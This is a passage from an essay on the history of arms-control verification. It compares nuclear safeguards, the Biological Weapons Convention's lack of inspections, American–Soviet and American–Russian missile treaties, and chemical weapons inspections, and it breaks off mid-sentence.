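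A committee met in Vienna from June 1970 to March 1971 to write a model agreement. Any IAEA member could take part, including India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, which had little or no intention of signing the treaty. The committee produced the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. The agency's board asked its director general to use it as the basis for negotiating with each country.

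The committee spent much of its time on how the IAEA would know where a country kept its nuclear material. Myron Kratzer, an American official, wanted the agency to have as much information as possible. Instead, the model agreement allows the agency to require only the minimum it needs, and the agency relies on each state to declare what it has. South Africa wanted to limit the agency further by confining inspectors to the material that a state had reported. The Hungarian delegate objected that a state could then decide what the agency would see, and most delegations agreed. The final text gave the IAEA a right to "special inspections" when routine ones revealed irregularities. The negotiators also deleted the definition of "verification" from the glossary, leaving that argument and several others for later.

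The system's central method is bookkeeping. If a plant starts the year with 50 kilograms of plutonium, receives 30 and ships out 20, it should have 60 left. If inspectors measure 58, the missing two could be a measurement error, material stuck in the pipes, or theft. Inspectors use seals and surveillance devices to check that nobody has moved material between visits. The amounts that matter, which the agency calls significant quantities, are 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, according to Bunn's *International Safeguards*. In a plant that handled 5,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error would be 50 kilograms, or about six significant quantities, so bookkeeping works much better at a small reactor than at a big reprocessing plant.

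The Vienna committee also lowered the aim of safeguards. In Article III, the aim is "preventing diversion" of nuclear energy to weapons. In INFCIRC/153, it is timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities, in the hope that the risk of early detection will deter it. Roehrlich concludes that the committee partially renegotiated the NPT and limited its force. This is the main drawback of having left the terms until after signature, but its size is hard to judge because West Germany and its partners had made the same objections before 1968. They might have obtained equally modest terms then, or kept the treaty from being finished.

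They were also in a strong position after signing, because they had not yet ratified. West Germany signed in November 1969 but ratified only in May 1975, two years after Euratom and the IAEA signed a safeguards agreement. Japan, which had more experience of hosting inspectors than any other country, waited until 1976. The countries with the largest civilian industries to open up did not bind themselves until they knew what inspectors could do, and those terms were settled only after they had signed.

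### Iraq in 1991 and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and had a safeguards agreement from 1972. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and accounted for the reactor fuel there. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors returned with far wider powers from the UN Security Council and found that Iraq had been working for years on ways to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on in other buildings at Tuwaitha. One method used huge electromagnets to separate the isotopes, a technique from the wartime American bomb project that most experts thought obsolete.

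Iraq built its nuclear programme around material and plants that it had not declared. An inspector can account for every gram in a country's records and still miss facilities that never appear in them. In a paper for the agency's General Conference, IAEA staff had described their inspection goals as confirming in good time that a facility's records were correct.

The agency already had some authority to look beyond the material that states reported. The Vienna committee had rejected South Africa's proposal to limit inspectors to reported material and had created special inspections for suspicious cases, but the agency almost never used them. When it requested one in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

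In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it has to report on nuclear research, uranium production and nuclear-related imports and exports, even where these involve no material that inspectors would previously have counted. Inspectors can visit places the state has not declared as nuclear, in some cases with only two hours' notice. They can also take environmental samples, typically by wiping surfaces with cloth. A few particles of dust may reveal that someone has enriched uranium in a room, even after the equipment has been removed.

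Article III sets no deadline for accepting this protocol, and states treat it as voluntary. By the end of 2025, 144 countries had one in force. Iran signed in 2003 but never ratified, and its dispute with the agency is partly about undeclared sites. A government that wants to hide nuclear activity can therefore stay under the older rules, which failed in Iraq, without breaking the NPT.

### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

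In 1968 Britain proposed to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Armies had used chemical weapons on a large scale, and many wanted to keep them. Few generals had much faith in germs, which act slowly and can infect the attacker's own troops. The British draft treaty of 1969 would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a country had used biological weapons. That November, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons whatever other countries did.

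Nixon's decision removed the usual reason for insisting on inspection. In the test ban talks, the United States had worried about giving up something valuable while the Soviet Union secretly kept it. This time it had already given up its biological weapons, so it would lose nothing more by accepting an unverified Soviet promise. The Soviet Union dropped its opposition to a separate biological treaty in March 1971, but it was no more willing to admit inspectors than it had been in 1963. Inspection would have been difficult anyway, because the steel fermenters that make vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a weapons laboratory may look much like a hospital laboratory.

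The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It bans germs and toxins whose type and quantity a state cannot justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not for use in a weapon, so an inspector who found anthrax would still have to determine why the laboratory had it.

Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention lets a party that believes another is in breach complain to the UN Security Council, but it doesn't provide for inspections. The complaining state must supply whatever evidence it has, and it has no right to enter the other country to gather more. The Council may then investigate, and all parties must cooperate if it does. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into its own conduct. No party used the article for almost fifty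 years. In October 2022, Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories and asked for an investigation. Only Russia and China voted for it.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, and it expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing. In the mid-1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made civilian medical products and served as cover for weapons research. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the wider programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

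In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The US government suspected the truth but could not prove it, and a complaint under Article VI would have met a Soviet veto. The West learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

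Visits produced some evidence once they became possible. American and British specialists toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced that they had seen an offensive programme, although their hosts kept them out of some areas. In 1992 the American, British and Russian governments agreed to further reciprocal visits, but these petered out in arguments over access to military laboratories and over Russian access to American companies.

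### VEREX and the failed protocol

In 1991 the convention's members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group resembled the 1958 Conference of Experts on nuclear tests, but it began work seventeen years after the treaty took effect. In four sessions during 1992 and 1993 it considered 21 measures. Some could be done from a distance, such as satellite surveillance and reading a country's scientific publications. Others needed access to a site, including interviews with staff, medical examinations and instruments to monitor a plant continuously.

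The experts assessed each measure's cost, its effect on commercial secrets and whether it could be used to distinguish banned work from permitted work. They also considered measures in combination, since a declaration is more useful if someone can visit and check it. In their September 1993 report, they concluded that some measures would strengthen the convention and could increase confidence "to varying degrees". This was enough to justify negotiations, but the experts did not claim that any measure or combination of measures would reliably expose a hidden programme.

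From 1995 to 2001 a second body, the Ad Hoc Group, held 24 sessions on a legally binding protocol. The protocol would have created an international organisation to make regular visits to declared biological facilities and investigate suspicious ones. Governments could not agree on how far the visits should go, or on whether members should still restrict exports to one another. In March 2001 the chairman circulated a 210-page compromise. In July the new Bush administration rejected both his text and the approach behind it, and the negotiations collapsed.

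The United States argued that the protocol would not improve compliance and would harm American security and commercial interests. The experience in Iraq partly supported the first argument, because routine visits to declared sites are a poor way to find undeclared ones. But the protocol also provided for investigations of suspect sites. Critics such as the biologist Matthew Meselson thought that the decision to reject it undermined efforts against weapons proliferation.

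The second argument applied to government work as well as drug companies' patents. In September 2001 the public learned that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, in which they built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small germ production plant from ordinary commercial equipment. Officials said that they needed to understand the threat and that the work was legal. A foreign inspector might well have disagreed, and similar work in another country would certainly have alarmed the American government.

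### The working group in 2026

Governments did not resume formal work on verification for 21 years. In 2022 the convention's members created a working group. According to the United Nations' summary (2026), the group's mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures", and verification is one of its seven subjects. The group works by consensus, so any member can block the result.

Its ninth session took place in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had by then agreed on about 93.5% of the draft report, counting passages they had accepted only in informal talks. That figure overstates how much was settled, because all agreement is provisional until the whole document is adopted. On the first morning, several delegations refused to confirm passages they had already accepted informally, and the chairman,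 a Brazilian ambassador, asked why they had sent anyone to the informal talks.

On verification, the draft proposes another working group, open to all members, and lists what that group might discuss. It would not create an inspectorate. Delegates had agreed to almost all of the list by the end of the session but still had to decide whether any eventual arrangements could be legally binding. The United States had raised questions about the phrase "legally binding", and India wanted any arrangements to apply equally to all members. Iran and Russia had objected to the draft in earlier sessions.

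The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027. Italy's ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already quietly asking whether another forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, an obvious choice for this. Even if the group succeeds in December, its members will only have agreed to discuss the kinds of questions VEREX examined in 1992.

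### Why one treaty acquired inspectors

Several differences between the treaties could explain these results, and two cases are too few to tell which ones matter. The Additional Protocol is a helpful third case because it used the same inspectorate as the original NPT safeguards, but states had no clear obligation to accept the protocol.

| | NPT safeguards agreements | Additional Protocol | Biological weapons protocol |
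|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to accept checks | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline | Eighteen months from the start of talks | None | None |
| Existing inspectorate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Material that inspectors can count | Yes | Partly; it also targets undeclared activity | No |
| Great powers' defence sites open to checks | No | No | Yes |
| Result | All but 12 non-nuclear parties by December 2018 | In force in 144 countries by the end of 2025 | Abandoned in 2001 |

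The NPT's deadline for concluding safeguards agreements probably mattered less than the obligation to conclude them. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not conclude its agreement until 1992, and Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* counts twelve non-nuclear parties that still had none in December 2018. Most of the latecomers had little or no nuclear industry, and the treaty sets no penalty for being late. The deadline did put pressure on the Vienna committee, which finished a year before the first agreements were due. But the biological weapons negotiators also had a target date, the review conference of late 2001, and still failed to reach agreement.

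Parties to the non-proliferation treaty had already accepted a duty to admit inspectors, so governments in Vienna argued over how much those inspectors should see. The biological weapons convention imposed no such duty, and in Geneva in 2001 a government could refuse inspection altogether without breaching it. Most countries have accepted the Additional Protocol without being obliged to, which suggests that a duty is not essential, but the holdouts include some of the countries that inspectors most want to visit.

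The IAEA's existing inspectorate was clearly useful, because it had eight years of practice and a set of rules to build on. But it can't have been essential, since the Chemical Weapons Convention built an inspectorate from scratch in the 1990s. Roehrlich describes a 1955 meeting in Geneva where the American physicist Isidor Rabi explained the idea behind nuclear inspections. A country that asked the new agency for a kilogram of enriched uranium would agree, as in any contract, to let the agency supervise it. Nobody could offer a similar bargain in biology, because germs occur in nature and fermenters are ordinary industrial goods.

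Plutonium is also much easier to account for than bacteria, because it does not reproduce. If a country has 100 kilograms of plutonium under seal, an inspector can come back in six months and expect to find 100 kilograms. A government could destroy its whole stock of bacteria before an inspection and regrow it afterwards from a vial, so inspectors would have to judge a laboratory's purpose from its equipment, staff and records. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe treat this difficulty in telling military from civilian use as a general problem for arms control. Even with nuclear material, inspectors can count only what they know about, as Iraq demonstrated.

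Commercial secrecy only partly explains why the biological weapons treaty lacked verification, because the nuclear industry had the same fears. West German, Italian and Japanese officials worried about industrial espionage, and negotiators reassured them by letting host countries reject individual inspectors and requiring the agency to limit the information it asked for. Similar rules might have satisfied the drug companies.

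Military secrecy was different, because the nuclear-weapon states never had to solve that problem for themselves. Under the NPT, inspectors visited other countries' civilian plants but not the superpowers' weapons complexes. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev recalled that around 1963 Moscow became an especially strict advocate of safeguards, largely because it feared a West German bomb. Moscow could take this position without risking its own secrets, because no inspectors would come to the Soviet Union. The biological convention binds all its parties equally, so a protocol would have opened American and Russian biodefence laboratories to inspection as well as those of smaller countries. India's demand in 2026 for equal treatment would rule out an exemption like the one in the NPT.

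States could probably agree on a duty to accept safeguards in 1968 because nuclear material can be counted and the great powers were exempt, and that duty then made it likely that detailed rules would follow. If so, adding an equivalent of Article III to the biological convention in 1972 would have been a good idea but unrealistic. The Soviet Union, which was about to build Biopreparat, would hardly have signed a promise to negotiate inspections of its own laboratories within eighteen months.

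### What an unverified ban was worth

People who work on the biological convention don't usually regard it as a failure. CBW Events accepts that it has no verification and little institutional support, but argues that biological weapons have not spread as many commentators feared, and that the treaty played a major part in this. The ban gives governments a shared rule to appeal to and forces any state that breaks it to work in secret. When Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet programme in 1992, other governments could ask for access and explanations on the grounds that it had violated the treaty.

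It is hard to say how much of the restraint the treaty caused. Most armies had doubts about germ weapons before 1972, and some would have left them alone without any treaty. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while the treaty was in force. Without verification, states that complied also had no way to prove it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

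The defence is strongest for a country like the United States in 1972, which had already decided to give up biological weapons. The convention gave it a legal claim on the Soviet Union in exchange for something it no longer used. Its position would have been very different if it had still valued its arsenal and had dismantled it only because the Soviet Union promised to do the same.

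## American–Soviet and American–Russian missile treaties, 1972 to 2026

In May 1972, about six weeks after the biological weapons ban opened for signature, President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow limiting weapons that both countries meant to keep. The agreements came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which had lasted two and a half years. The ABM Treaty restricted defences against missiles. The Interim Agreement, which was to last five years, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

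The Soviet Union still refused to admit inspectors, so both governments relied on national technical means, mainly satellite photographs. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into how to verify an agreement without entering the other side's territory. The negotiators then limited things that satellites could count.

### Counting silos from space

The Interim Agreement barred new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, which left the United States with 1,054 launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. Most launchers for these missiles were silos, concrete-lined shafts that take many months to dig and are hard to hide from overhead cameras. The agreement did not limit warheads, which sit under a missile's nose cone. A missile with three warheads looks much like a missile with one.

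It also allowed both countries to modernise their missiles. The United States later put 550 Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, into existing silos. This raised the number of warheads in those silos from 550 to 1,650 without changing the number of launchers.

Verification only partly explains this gap. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban on multiple warheads with on-site inspection, which Moscow was certain to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed banning their production and deployment but not their testing, and Washington objected that nobody could check a production ban from outside the country. The United States was ahead in the technology, and the dispute over inspection also suited the many American officials who wanted to keep it.

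Satellite monitoring works only if the other side doesn't obstruct it. According to the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*, each party promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, such as satellites, and "not to use deliberate concealment measures" that would impede them. The concealment promise did not require changes to existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could presumably continue.

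The Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body, handled complaints. In 1973 the United States asked about new silos of an unusual design at Soviet missile fields. The Soviet Union said they were launch control centres. The US government eventually accepted this explanation, but the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* still listed the silos among alleged Soviet violations. Analysts could count the silos in photographs but needed other evidence to determine their purpose.

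The next agreement, SALT II, limited warheads indirectly. Its negotiators counted each type of missile as carrying the largest number of warheads it had released in a flight test, which the other side could observe from a distance. The American Trident C-4, for instance, counted as carrying seven. The two countries signed SALT II in 1979 but never ratified it.

### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

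In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was replacing older missiles aimed at Europe with the SS-20, which carried three warheads and had a range of about 5,000 kilometres. Crews could move it on a launch vehicle and hide it, so satellites could not count SS-20s as reliably as missiles in silos. In 1979 NATO decided both to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe and to offer negotiations.

The proposed limit changed several times, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty [INF Treaty]*. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that both sides give up these missiles. The Soviet Union proposed a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft. The United States later suggested 140 launchers in Europe for each side, and at Reykjavik in October 1986 the two leaders settled on 100 warheads each worldwide, with none in Europe. At the same summit the Soviet Union agreed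 in principle to intrusive on-site verification.

The United States had insisted from the start that any agreement be effectively verifiable. On 4 March 1987, it proposed a draft treaty with a full set of verification terms. By July, the Soviet Union had accepted some of these terms in principle, including data exchange and inspections of missile stocks. On 22 July, Gorbachev agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles worldwide, along with a class of shorter-range ones. The two sides negotiated the limit and its verification at the same time, and both were still changing during the final year of talks.

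Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and gave the parties three years to destroy those they had. The seventeen articles came with a data memorandum, a protocol on inspections and a protocol on how to destroy the missiles. All three were legally part of the treaty, and the leaders signed them the same day.

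In the data memorandum, each side listed every missile, launcher and base it had on 1 November 1987, with site diagrams and the dimensions of each weapon. The parties had to update the figures when the treaty entered into force and every six months afterwards. In May 1988 the two governments exchanged corrections to mistakes in the signed memorandum, including the number of launchers at an American base in West Germany and the map coordinates of a Soviet factory.

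The inspection protocol set out how inspectors could check these figures. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official history (Harahan, 2019), describes five kinds of inspection.

| Inspection | Purpose | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Confirm the declared numbers of missiles and launchers | One 60-day period, starting 30 days after entry into force |
| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles and equipment | Completed within three years |
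| Close-out | Confirm that a base had stopped all banned activity | Within 60 days of notice from the host |
| Short-notice | Look for banned missiles at current and former sites | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five years, then 10 for five years |
| Portal monitoring | Watch the gates of one factory day and night | Up to 30 inspectors, for up to 13 years |

The short-notice quota alone allowed each side 185 inspections over thirteen years. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on whether to allow three or seven a year.

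### The gates at Votkinsk

Late in the negotiations, the Soviet delegation announced that a factory at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, would keep assembling the SS-25. The treaty allowed this missile because of its longer range, but one of its stages looked like a stage of the banned SS-20. The Americans worried that the factory could make banned missiles and pass them off as SS-25s.

The negotiators let a resident American team watch the gates around the clock and patrol the fence, but gave it no access to the assembly line. The Soviet side later promised that nothing between the size of a bare SS-20 and the size of its launch canister would leave the factory, so the inspectors could ignore smaller shipments. Eight times a year, they could measure a missile stage inside its canister. The Soviet Union received the same right at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American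 Pershing II.

Monitoring the factory gates revealed few secrets, because inspectors needed to know only which missiles came out and the host could keep its production process to itself. But the method depended on both sides knowing where the factory was, and a team at the gates of Votkinsk could not detect a second, secret assembly plant.

### Why a ban was easier to check than a cap

If the negotiators had kept the Reykjavik limit of 100 warheads, the Soviet Union could have had 33 SS-20s, and a satellite photograph of one would not have shown a violation. The Americans would have had to establish that there were at least 34, probably by counting at several bases at once or by tagging each missile. Under a complete ban, one SS-20 anywhere after the three-year deadline was a violation.

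The ban also covered production and flight tests. A country that hid a few dozen missiles could not openly train crews to fire them, and testing them would carry a serious risk of discovery, so the stock would become less reliable over time. In ADST's oral history *The INF Treaty Part III Crossing the Finish Line* (2016), an American participant recalls that inspections lasted thirteen years because experts thought the missiles would be obsolescent by then.

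The treaty's rules for the three years of destruction give some idea of what a permanent cap would have needed. During that time, the parties could keep the remaining missiles only at listed sites or in transit between those sites. A journey could take no more than 25 days, and within 48 hours of its end the owner had to report the route, with at least one location for every four days of travel. These rules required no further reports once the last missile was destroyed.

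Washington had earlier demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site at short notice, but dropped this demand after the two sides agreed on a worldwide ban. It did so partly because a ban was a simpler limit and partly because American officials had begun to worry about Soviet inspectors using the same right in the United States. A ban makes a violation easier to recognise, but inspectors still have to find the missile.

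### The Senate and the inspection terms

The Reagan administration had six months to build an inspection agency for the INF Treaty. In January 1988 the president ordered the Defense Department to set up the On-Site Inspection Agency, which opened in February in a temporary office with about forty military staff and a few civilians. By summer it had to be ready to inspect 130 sites in the Soviet Union and allied countries and to escort Soviet teams at 31 American sites. Harahan quotes the general who had planned the agency as saying he started with "just an operational concept embedded in the INF Treaty".

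The negotiators had deliberately left some practical matters out of the treaty text. In March, April and May 1988, American and Soviet officers met in Moscow, Washington and Vienna and settled more than a hundred of them, such as flight call signs, measuring equipment, and whether inspectors could bring a compass and a flashlight. But the talks showed that Soviet officers read some of the inspection rules more narrowly than the Americans did.

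The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had approved the INF Treaty by 17 votes to 2, but the Democratic leader, Robert Byrd, postponed the full Senate's debate, which was due to start on 9 May. According to the Los Angeles Times' *INF Pact Debate Put Off in Jolt to Summit Hopes*, senators wanted to resolve four problems first: the Soviet reading of the inspection rules, whether the administration would pay for better surveillance satellites, the definition of a weapon, and the treaty's application to "futuristic" weapons. Reagan was due in Moscow on 29 May and wanted to bring an approved treaty.

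Secretary of State George Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, dealt with nine disputed inspection points in Geneva on 11 and 12 May. Their agreement gave inspectors access to every building within a site's boundaries and to any container or vehicle big enough to hold certain missile stages, even if it was too small for a whole missile. If inspectors could not tell what was inside a launch canister, the host country had to resolve their doubts. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Settle All INF Snags* reported that the Soviet side also dropped its claim to a veto over the use of cameras and other equipment.

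A Soviet military commentator had said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets say verification issues are no problem* that the verification issues were "not fundamental issues". Shevardnadze disagreed, calling them very serious problems that required political decisions. Byrd complained that the administration had told senators "all the i's were dotted and the t's were crossed", and that this had turned out to be untrue.

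On 26 May the Senate voted 96 to 0 to incorporate the Geneva agreements into the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Tackles Issue of Pact Interpretation*, 1988). The next day it approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, on condition that the Soviet government accept the new documents as equal in force to the treaty. The Soviets agreed, and the treaty entered into force on 1 June.

It is unclear how much the delay changed the terms. American officials had expected to win most of the nine points anyway and suspected that Soviet officers had raised them to look tough. But the Senate gave both governments a deadline and made the clarifications binding. If the disagreements had come up a few months later, American inspectors would have discovered them at Soviet missile sites, when Washington could no longer use ratification as leverage.

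### What happened after the inspections

By May 1991, the parties to the INF Treaty had destroyed 2,692 missiles, including the last declared SS-20. Inspections ended in 2001 as planned, but the treaty's ban had no end date. From 2014 to 2018, the US State Department reported that Russia was violating the ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States accused Russia of breaching it with a new cruise missile, the 9M729, which Russia said could not fly as far as 500 kilometres.

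By then neither country had a right to inspect the other's missiles under the treaty. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) suggested that Russia show the missile to American experts, citing the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a model. Russia displayed one in January 2019, but the Americans stayed away because they could not determine a missile's range from a static display. The United States withdrew from the treaty that August. The thirteen-year limit on inspections was a reasonable guess at how long the old missiles would matter, but it did not allow for new ones.

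### START I

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, covered the long-range missiles and bombers that both countries regarded as the core of their defence. Neither would give them up, so the treaty capped their numbers. It allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. In 1988 the US defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, had told senators that START would probably need "some form of challenge inspections", beyond what the INF Treaty provided.

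The negotiators assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, listed in a data memorandum, rather than trying to count every warhead. A missile assigned ten warheads counted as ten even if it carried only six. Inspectors could visit a few missiles each year to check that none carried more than its assigned number.

That kind of visit raised a practical problem because the shape of a warhead is secret. The host could cover the warheads, as long as an inspector could still count them. It is difficult to settle on paper how thick a cover can be before it hides an extra warhead.

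In June 1989, President George H. W. Bush proposed trying out verification measures before the treaty was finished, and the two countries' foreign ministers agreed to this at a meeting in Wyoming that September. The measures included practice inspections of warheads, early exchanges of data and demonstrations of tags for identifying individual missiles. In 1990, each side's inspectors practised inspecting the other's missiles and bombers while negotiators were still drafting the rules.

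The trials were a better use of technical work than the 1958 Conference of Experts, which met before governments had agreed to negotiate a test ban. By 1989 Washington and Moscow had accepted the main START limits, at Reykjavik in 1986, so the officers conducting the trials knew what they had to count. They could also report problems while negotiators could still change the text.

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed START I on 31 July 1991. The treaty had six protocols, including a 74-page protocol on inspections and others on destroying weapons, notifications and sharing data from missile tests. It provided for twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition, as well as permanent monitoring at factory gates. Much of this detail was needed because the treaty capped weapons instead of banning them, so inspectors had to distinguish thousands of legal weapons from any illegal ones.

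START I took more than three years to enter into force, mainly because the Soviet Union broke up and left long-range weapons in four countries. The treaty then ran for fifteen years, until 5 December 2009.

### The Moscow Treaty

In May 2002, Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, known as SORT or the Moscow Treaty. It required each country to reduce its strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 31 December 2012. The treaty had five short articles and no verification terms of its own, and it did not define a warhead or specify how to count one. The two countries agreed in it that START I remained in force, and both expected to keep using START I inspections and data.

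This worked only in part, because the two treaties counted different things. START I inspectors checked that a missile carried no more than its assigned number of warheads, while the American promise in the Moscow Treaty concerned warheads actually deployed. Suppose Russia had 100 missiles, each assigned ten warheads under START I, and said it had reduced the load on each to four. If so, it would have 400 deployed warheads, but START I would still count 1,000. An inspector who found four warheads on one missile would have useful evidence about that missile but no agreed total to compare it with.

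START I was also due to expire three years before the Moscow Treaty's deadline. The Carnegie Endowment's *Looking Back* (2007) noted that the Bush administration preferred to let START I and its verification protocol lapse, and both lapsed in December 2009. The Moscow Treaty then remained in force without any inspections for fourteen months, until New START replaced it.

Neither government seems to have suffered much from the treaty's lack of verification terms. Bush had announced the American reductions before the treaty was signed and said that the United States would make them whatever Russia did. Like Nixon with biological weapons, he gave up little by accepting a promise he could not fully check. The treaty is therefore an example of two countries leaving out verification terms they didn't much need. They could also rely on verification under START I for eight years. A first agreement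 between rivals would have no earlier treaty to rely on.

### New START

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The parties exchanged data twice a year, gave every missile and bomber its own identifying number, and could make up to eighteen inspections a year.

The negotiators replaced the warhead numbers that START I had assigned to each type of missile with counts of the warheads actually deployed. At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and the host opened it so that they could count its warheads. Bombers still counted as one warhead each, however many weapons they could carry. The permanent team at Votkinsk did not return.

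The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 that December. The Senate also required the president to certify, before the treaty entered into force and every year afterwards, that American satellites and sensors and the treaty's inspections were together sufficient to monitor Russian compliance. The treaty entered into force in February 2011, and the two governments extended it by five years in 2021.

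Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Putin suspended Russia's participation, though his government said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data. Without inspectors at the bases, American officials could later report only that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly at times.

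New START expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. Moscow says it received no reply, according to *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, from the Vietnamese news site VietNamNet. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked.

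President Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, but China wants the United States and Russia to make deep cuts first. China has more than 600 warheads, and the other two have over 5,000 each. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised further dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no agreement on weapons.

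The United States and Russia now monitor each other's long-range forces mainly through national technical means, such as satellites. They also notify each other of long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, which does not depend on New START and which Russia said in 2023 it would continue to observe. Satellites still let them count silos and submarines in port, but do not show how many warheads a missile carries, and either country could add warheads to existing missiles without building new launchers. The same was true in 1972, but the Interim Agreement barred both sides from hiding their launchers. New START contained a similar rule, which expired with the treaty.

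## Chemical weapons and the comprehensive test ban: terms in the treaty, details left to a commission

American and Soviet officers settled the practical details of INF inspections in three months of meetings in 1988. In the 1990s, governments negotiated the chemical weapons and test ban treaties, which were open to every country and so needed a larger forum than talks between two armies. Governments wrote the main rights and duties into each treaty and left the procedures to a preparatory commission of all the signatories. Each commission drafted manuals, chose instruments and hired staff so that inspectors could start work when the treaty took effect.

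The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force a little over four years later. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and has still not entered into force.

### Trial inspections at chemical plants

Chemical weapons come from the same industry as pesticides, plastics and ink. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some ballpoint inks and can be converted into mustard gas in one step. A ban that covered only military stocks would have left countries free to make more, so the negotiators in Geneva wanted inspectors in civilian plants as well. Chemical companies worried that inspections would expose their trade secrets, and defence ministries worried about secrets unrelated to chemicals.

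From 1988, more than a dozen governments carried out trial inspections at chemical plants in their own countries and reported the results to the negotiators. The trials covered practical questions, such as which production records an inspector needs to see. Britain also practised inspections at its own military sites. Its officials found that a host could usually protect secrets by covering equipment or limiting who entered a room, and still show inspectors that the site held no chemical weapons. This finding became the basis for the treaty's rules on "managed access". As with the START rehearsals of 1990, negotiators could still change the text if a procedure did not work.

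Governments consulted the companies too, notably at a conference in Canberra in 1989. The main American trade association for chemical manufacturers came to support the treaty and lobbied for it before the Senate approved it 74 to 26 in April 1997. The American drug industry never gave the biological weapons protocol comparable support.

### What the Verification Annex fixed

The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. Its Verification Annex has eleven parts and is much longer than the main text. It sets different rules for three lists of chemicals, grouped by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics, is on the third list. A government must declare any site that makes more than 30 tonnes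 of it a year, and inspectors may visit if the site makes more than 200 tonnes.

The annex also limits how many inspections a country can receive each year at sites that make chemicals on the third list and at a broad class of other chemical plants. The combined limit is three plus 5% of the declared sites, or 20 if that is lower, so a country with 100 such sites can receive up to eight inspections a year.

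These routine inspections check what a government has declared. For undeclared sites, the convention provides challenge inspections, in which one member can ask the treaty's inspectors to visit any place in another member's territory. The United States had proposed something similar in 1984, when the Soviet Union was certain to refuse. After the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, American officials began to worry about their own secret sites, much as they did over the INF Treaty. In 1991 the United States proposed giving the inspected country more control over access.

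The final text gives the host some time and some control, but no right to refuse:

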